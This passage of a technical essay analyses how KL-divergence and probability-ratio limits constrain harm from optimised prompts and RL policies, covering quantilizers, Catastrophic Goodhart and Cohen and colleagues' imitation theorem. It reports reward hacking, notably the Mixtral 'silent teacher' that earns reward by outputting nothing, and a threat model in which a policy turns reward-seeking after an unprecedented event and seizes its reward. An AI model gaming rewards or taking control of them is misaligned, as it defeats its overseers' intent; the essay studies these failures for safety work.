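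If the score runs from 0 to 1, as accuracy does, a developer can choose a limit on the divergence from the prior in advance. Sampling in proportion to μ(x) · exp(score/β) makes no prompt more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the prior μ, so the divergence is at most 1/β. With β = 0.2, the limit is 5 nats. But exp(score/β) is then only 1.6 times as large for a prompt with 100% accuracy as for one with 90%, so the sampler will often return a 90% prompt if such prompts are more common under the prior. Lowering β favors the more accurate prompt more strongly but also raises the limit.

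The other difficulty is computation. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that estimating averages under one distribution by reweighting draws from another takes roughly e^KL draws. At 6.9 nats that is about 1,000 draws, which is practical. If an exact sampler for the membership task diverged by 147 nats, it would be about 10⁶⁴. Metropolis–Hastings may need far fewer steps, but when the divergence is that large, nobody can check its output against reweighted draws from the prior.

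Even without such a check, the current methods are slow. BayesPO proposes 160,000 token changes for a typical task and takes about ten times as long as APE. The rule-finding method takes about 15 times as long as a single run of the procedure it extends.

### Readable prompts can still be heavily selected

Keeping prompts readable does limit selection, because a prompt's surprisal caps its equivalent n. But an ordinary ten-token prompt has a surprisal of 34 nats, which allows an equivalent n of 590 trillion. A search that picks the best of a billion fluent prompts always returns a fluent prompt, yet it may select by as much as 20.7 nats.

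How much we can infer from a prompt's readability therefore depends on how the search works. A search that penalizes improbable text will usually produce readable prompts whether it tries ten candidates or ten million, so their readability is hardly evidence that it tried only a few. The membership prompt, for example, reads like an ordinary instruction, but it came from a long search that cut accuracy by 32 points.

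## What does a small divergence guarantee about the model's behaviour?

A search can stay within a few nats of its prior and still do harm, because the limits so far only cap how much more often something bad happens than under the baseline. The most favourable result of this kind is a bound on harm that Jessica Taylor published in 2016 for a design she called a quantilizer. It also shows what the baseline must be like for the cap to be useful. As before, steps without a cited source are derived here.

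### Costs that rise by at most a known factor

A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests weighting the actions by how likely a person is to take them. In a prompt search, the actions are prompts and the base distribution is μ.

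The quantilizer spreads its choice over a fraction q of the base distribution, so no prompt becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the expected damage from sending prompt x to the model. Multiplying each prompt's probability by its cost and adding up gives

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under μ.

This holds even if nobody knows the cost function. In the earlier example, with the ordinary request A, the unusual variant B and the dangerous wording C, suppose each bad event costs a million dollars. A prompt drawn from μ costs $910 on average, so a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most $9,100 on average. If C scores highest and A lowest, the quantilizer returns C 1% of the time, B 9% and A 90%, and its actual average cost is $9,091.

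Best-of-ten has the same factor of ten, but it returns a prompt from the top tenth only 65% of the time, while the quantilizer always does. No other method can get a higher expected score while keeping the factor at 1/q for every possible cost. The whole cost could fall on any single prompt, and the average cost would then rise by the same factor as that prompt's probability, so no prompt's probability may rise by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit because it gives the top-scoring prompts as much probability as the limit allows. The forum post *When to use quantilization* describes the result as the best guaranteed value available when the hidden part of the utility can only be a loss.

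MIRI lists repeated use as one condition under which quantilizers do badly. If a developer picks a new prompt each day with a 0.1-quantilizer and the total harm is the sum of each day's harm, the expected total is at most ten times what the base distribution would produce. If the harm requires a particular combination of prompts over ten days, that factor can reach ten billion. Quantilizers can also do badly when the base distribution's ordinary actions are already very harmful or very valuable. Large benefits may offset large harms in the base distribution, but the quantilizer can multiply the harms by ten without preserving the benefits.

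The guarantee also requires the average cost under μ to be small. For a search over prompts, that average covers everything in the output mixture, including harmful requests and strings unlike anything the developer has tested. If one prompt in a million under μ leads to damage of ten billion dollars, the average cost is at least $10,000 per prompt. A limit of ten times that average would still allow an expected cost of $100,000 per prompt, which is too high to be reassuring.

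### An average divergence guarantees much less

Quantilizers and best-of-n limit the probability ratio for every outcome. Many training methods instead penalize the KL divergence, which is an average and can be small even when the ratio for a rare outcome is enormous.

Suppose a disaster would cost a trillion dollars and has probability one in a trillion under the base distribution, so its expected cost is one dollar. Raising its probability to one in 10,000 raises the expected cost to $100 million, but the KL divergence from the base distribution is only 0.0017 nats. A 0.1-quantilizer can diverge by 2.3 nats, yet it would keep the expected cost to at most ten dollars.

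*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a quantity has a heavy tail under the base distribution, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average for that quantity with a KL divergence from the base arbitrarily close to zero. If the tail is light, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average. The paper is mainly concerned with errors in a reward model. If those errors are heavy-tailed, a policy may get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the base model.

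They also checked whether reward models have heavy tails. The rewards that one model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, which implies a light tail. They then used a faster variant of GCG to search for high-reward strings. The best string had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats under the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time and otherwise left the chat model alone would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, far less than ordinary selection could gain with the same divergence.

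The same example applies to searched strings in general. Best-of-n reaches a divergence of 13.35 nats at about 1.7 million draws, which makes no outcome more than about 1.7 million times as likely. The policy with the optimized string has the same divergence but makes that string about 10⁵⁸⁰ times as likely.

The KL divergence alone sets only a weak limit on rare events, as mutual information did. A divergence of one nat allows an event with base probability one in a million to reach a probability of 9.5%. Best-of-six also diverges by about one nat, but it raises the event's probability to at most six in a million. A developer who wants a guarantee about rare harm therefore needs to know both the size of the divergence and how the search produced it.

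### How far the training text vouches for a prompt

Prediction error is also a cost that is never negative, so the quantilizer's inequality applies to it. Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict general text, lowers the error averaged over the contexts in that text. Let ε be the average KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from the true one, and take a group of contexts that makes up a share δ of the text. The group contributes δ times its own average error to the total, and the other contexts can't contribute less than zero. Hence

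average error in the group ≤ ε/δ.

| Share of the text | Limit on the group's average error, if ε = 0.1 nats |
|---|---|
| One half | 0.2 nats |
| One tenth | 1 nat |
| One hundredth | 10 nats |
| One in a million | 100,000 nats |
| One in a billion | 100 million nats |

Guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens gives an error of at most 10.4 nats. The limit is therefore no better than guessing once the group makes up less than about 1% of the text, and it is useless at one in a billion.

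A similar calculation applies to safety training. Suppose a model fails to refuse 0.1% of the dangerous requests used to train it. Every failure could come from a single style of request that makes up 0.1% of those examples, in which case the model complies whenever somebody uses that style.

None of this shows that models fail on rare prompts. An ordinary ten-token sentence at perplexity 30 has a share of about one in 590 trillion, and the limit for it alone is 59 trillion nats, yet models usually answer such sentences sensibly. We trust them to do so because the sentence belongs to a large group of similar ones, which we assume the model treats alike. A string of odd tokens may have no such group, because even its neighbours, taken together, are rare in the training text. The low average error then gives no information about how the model responds to it.

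A text prior therefore measures selection and also identifies the contexts where training gives some assurance about the model. If μ is the distribution of the training text, a search that keeps the best of ten prompts drawn from μ returns contexts whose average error is at most ten times the average under μ, or one nat per token in the example. A uniform prior over token strings is an equally valid way to measure selection, but the model wasn't trained to predict well after random tokens, so its average error under that prior, and therefore the bound, could be any size.

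*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) analyses a related mismatch, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". It gives a case where common training objectives favour a bad student over a nearly perfect one, because the bad student generates the training contexts and the good one does poorly in a context it would rarely reach by itself. The usual correction multiplies each error by the ratio of how often the candidate reaches the context to how often the model that generated it does. That ratio can be arbitrarily large for rare contexts, so Liu and colleagues cap it at one. Some of their guarantees also assume that no student makes any response more than a fixed factor more likely than the teacher does. Best-of-n satisfies this kind of condition automatically.

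### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A model also differs from the people whose text it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this gap in reinforcement learning, where developers often penalize the trained model's KL divergence from a base model that imitates people. Developers hope that a policy close to the base model is also close to the people it imitates.

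KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two places each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. Cohen and colleagues give a short counterexample. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitator, which training tries to reduce, is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

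We can apply the counterexample to priors over prompts. Suppose that real users send A and B in the proportions given earlier and never send C, while a text model gives C a probability of one in a thousand. The users diverge from the text model by 0.001 nats, so the text model predicts them almost perfectly by the usual measure. The ten-draw search from the earlier example diverges from the text model by 0.13 nats, but its divergence from the users is infinite because about one run in a hundred returns C, which users never send.

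The factor-n bound doesn't depend on good imitation if the developer measures the rate of bad events under the text model directly. A developer can't safely infer that an accurate imitator will almost never do something just because people never do it. An imitation error of 0.01 nats allows the imitator to do it 1% of the time, and the best of 100 draws could then do it 63% of the time.

Small steps don't protect against this either. Suppose an event has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the original model, one in 10,000 after one round of training and one in ten after a second. The first round's model diverges from the original by 0.02 nats and the second's diverges from the first's by 0.6, but the final model diverges from the original by 22.7 nats. Limiting the probability ratio in each round does limit the overall ratio, because the ratios multiply.

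Training doesn't always measure divergence from the original model. If the reference model changes during training, a small final penalty isn't evidence that the trained model is still close to the original. *ARMOR* (2026) describes long reinforcement learning runs that penalize divergence from the best model found so far, and reports that performance deteriorated rapidly when the base model was the reference instead. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* raises a similar question about earlier methods.

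### What an unprecedented event allows

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every computable way of predicting the next action and weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program, as in the universal prior described earlier. After it has watched a trusted person act for a long time, something happens for the first time, which Cohen and colleagues call an unprecedented event, E.

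The proof constructs a rival for every program in the mixture:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Write a second program that copies it until E happens.
2. After E, have the second program search for a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, and predict the actions of that policy.
3. The second program is longer by Δ bits, which cover a description of E, a description of the reward, a target for the search and some fixed code. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
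4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. When E happens, programs that expect reward-seeking have at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight.

The imitator's probability for any sequence of actions is then at least 2^(−Δ) times the reward-seeking policy's probability for it. This is the same inequality as for a known prompt, with a program in place of the prompt. The proof therefore limits the KL divergence of the reward-seeking policy from the imitator to Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats (the theorem as printed has a looser constant). If Δ is 100, a policy can stay within the limit of 69 nats and still earn almost maximal reward from then on, for a hundred steps or a million, even though the person would never have acted that way.

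More data doesn't help much, because the length of the person's record does not appear in the bound. A longer record matters only because it includes more of the simple events, so the events that remain unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can also copy the imitator without adding to the divergence while it waits for such an event, then use all the divergence it is allowed afterwards.

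Cohen and colleagues assume that maximal reward is a bad outcome, since a capable system might get it by taking control of the reward. They don't conclude that another measure of distance would be better than KL divergence. Limiting KL divergence at least rules out any action that is impossible under the base policy. If developers instead limit total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the trained and base policies give to any set of actions, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward, even when the base policy perfectly copies the person it imitates.

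### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. A trained policy adjusted the teacher's words and earned reward when a small sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to unmodified Mixtral. They designed the policy to enforce the budget because a fixed penalty per token had either failed to restrain the policy or stopped it from learning.

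With a divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learned to output nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also dropped the blank lines between turns, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
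|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. Later ones added almost none, because by then Mixtral itself gave a high probability to another empty reply. Cohen and colleagues retrained the policies for conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the budget per token had halved. They recommend that developers track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

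They also argue that the teacher had moved further from real conversations than from Mixtral. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they find it implausible that one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They could not inspect the training data, so this is a guess. Web text contains many broken transcripts and empty templates, so repeated silence may be more common than they assume.

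The experiment supports part of the theory. A policy with a small budget pushed an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, and the imitator kept it going. The experiment doesn't test whether policies that maximize reward are easy to describe, which the theorem needs, because the pattern here, silence, is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. Cohen and colleagues did only seven training runs, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it had learned too little. The conference version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

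### How much of this applies to searched prompts

Unlike reinforcement learning, a prompt search changes the context and leaves the model unchanged. The theorem's budget measures how far a policy moves from the imitator given the same history. In a prompt search with one response per prompt, that distance is always zero, so all the selection has to be measured by how improbable the prompt is under the prior.

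An ideal imitator can assign a low surprisal to a long demonstration of behaviour that no person ever showed. Suppose that a prompt contains an unprecedented event followed by a long demonstration of a policy that always acts in the same way, and that the policy's program is Δ bits longer than the person's. The inequality in the proof limits the surprisal of the whole demonstration to Δ bits, however long it is. Each token that the imitator gives a probability below one half adds more than one bit to that total. If Δ is 100, fewer than 100 tokens can be that surprising, even in a demonstration of a million tokens, so the imitator gives the demonstrated behaviour a probability of at least one half at almost every token. A text prior would therefore assign the demonstration a surprisal of at most about 69 nats, even though it switches the imitator to the new behaviour.

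The Mixtral transcripts suggest a practical version. Once the teacher had been silent for a few turns, the unmodified model would mostly have continued the silence, so a prompt that already contained those turns should produce more silence without any training. The silent turns would use 10 to 20 nats, roughly the whole budget, compared with 34 nats for an ordinary ten-token sentence. The factor bound still holds, but at 20 nats it allows a factor of 485 million. The corresponding share of the output mixture is about two in a billion, too small for a normal test to detect.

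There are good reasons to doubt that the theorem applies unchanged to language models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that these models are not explicitly Bayesian imitators and that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic. The proof's rival programs search through possible policies after E, which might take more computation than any real network could do while producing a token. A prior that penalised running time, like the one described earlier, would give those programs much less weight. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry people who build increasingly careful systems.

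Unfamiliar text doesn't always produce unfamiliar behaviour. Some unreadable prompts produce nearly the same responses as plain sentences, and the assurance that training gives for the plain sentence then extends to the unreadable prompt. But a developer has to check each case, because low average error on training text can't be used to identify which unreadable prompts behave this way.

### A base policy that asks for help

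Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives actions X and Y probabilities of 0 and 1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the imitator never takes X, takes Y 70% of the time and asks for help otherwise.

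If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so an upper bound on divergence from the imitator also bounds divergence from the person. The set has to be wide enough to contain the true model at all times, and an earlier theorem gives a rule that ensures this with any chosen probability below one. Requests for help also become rare, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over infinite time is finite.

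Nobody knows how to compute this imitator, even approximately, for a real language model. A small collection of models might stand in for the plausible set, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, makes this limit the main objection. People can recognize a cured disease or a won chess game as a success even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

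*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a follow-up design that gives the optimizer more freedom and only occasionally calls in "mentors", who are trusted people or AI systems. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it considers a very large negative reward possible, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls below a threshold. Mentors also take over at random to explore, with a probability that falls to 10% by step 1,000 and 1% by step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that a mentor, never the optimizer, is the first to trigger any sufficiently simple event that a program can recognize. Mentors only have to know a safe action, and don't have to recognize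 every dangerous one. But this agent also reasons with a universal prior, so the proof is about an idealized design that nobody can run.

The pessimistic rule has a counterpart for priors over prompts that a developer could compute. The developer takes several text models and gives each prompt the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one of those models were the real distribution of users' prompts, a search that made no prompt more than n times as likely as this minimum would also make none more than n times as likely as users do. To sample from the minimum, the developer draws a prompt from one model, keeps it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's probability for the prompt, and otherwise asks a person for one. Existing text models disagree too much for this to work on whole prompts. In the measurements by Naous and colleagues, the surprisal of a typical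 20-token user message differed by 57 nats between the best and worst models. A developer who drew such a message from the best model would keep it about once in 10²⁵ tries, and would have to ask a person for a prompt the rest of the time.
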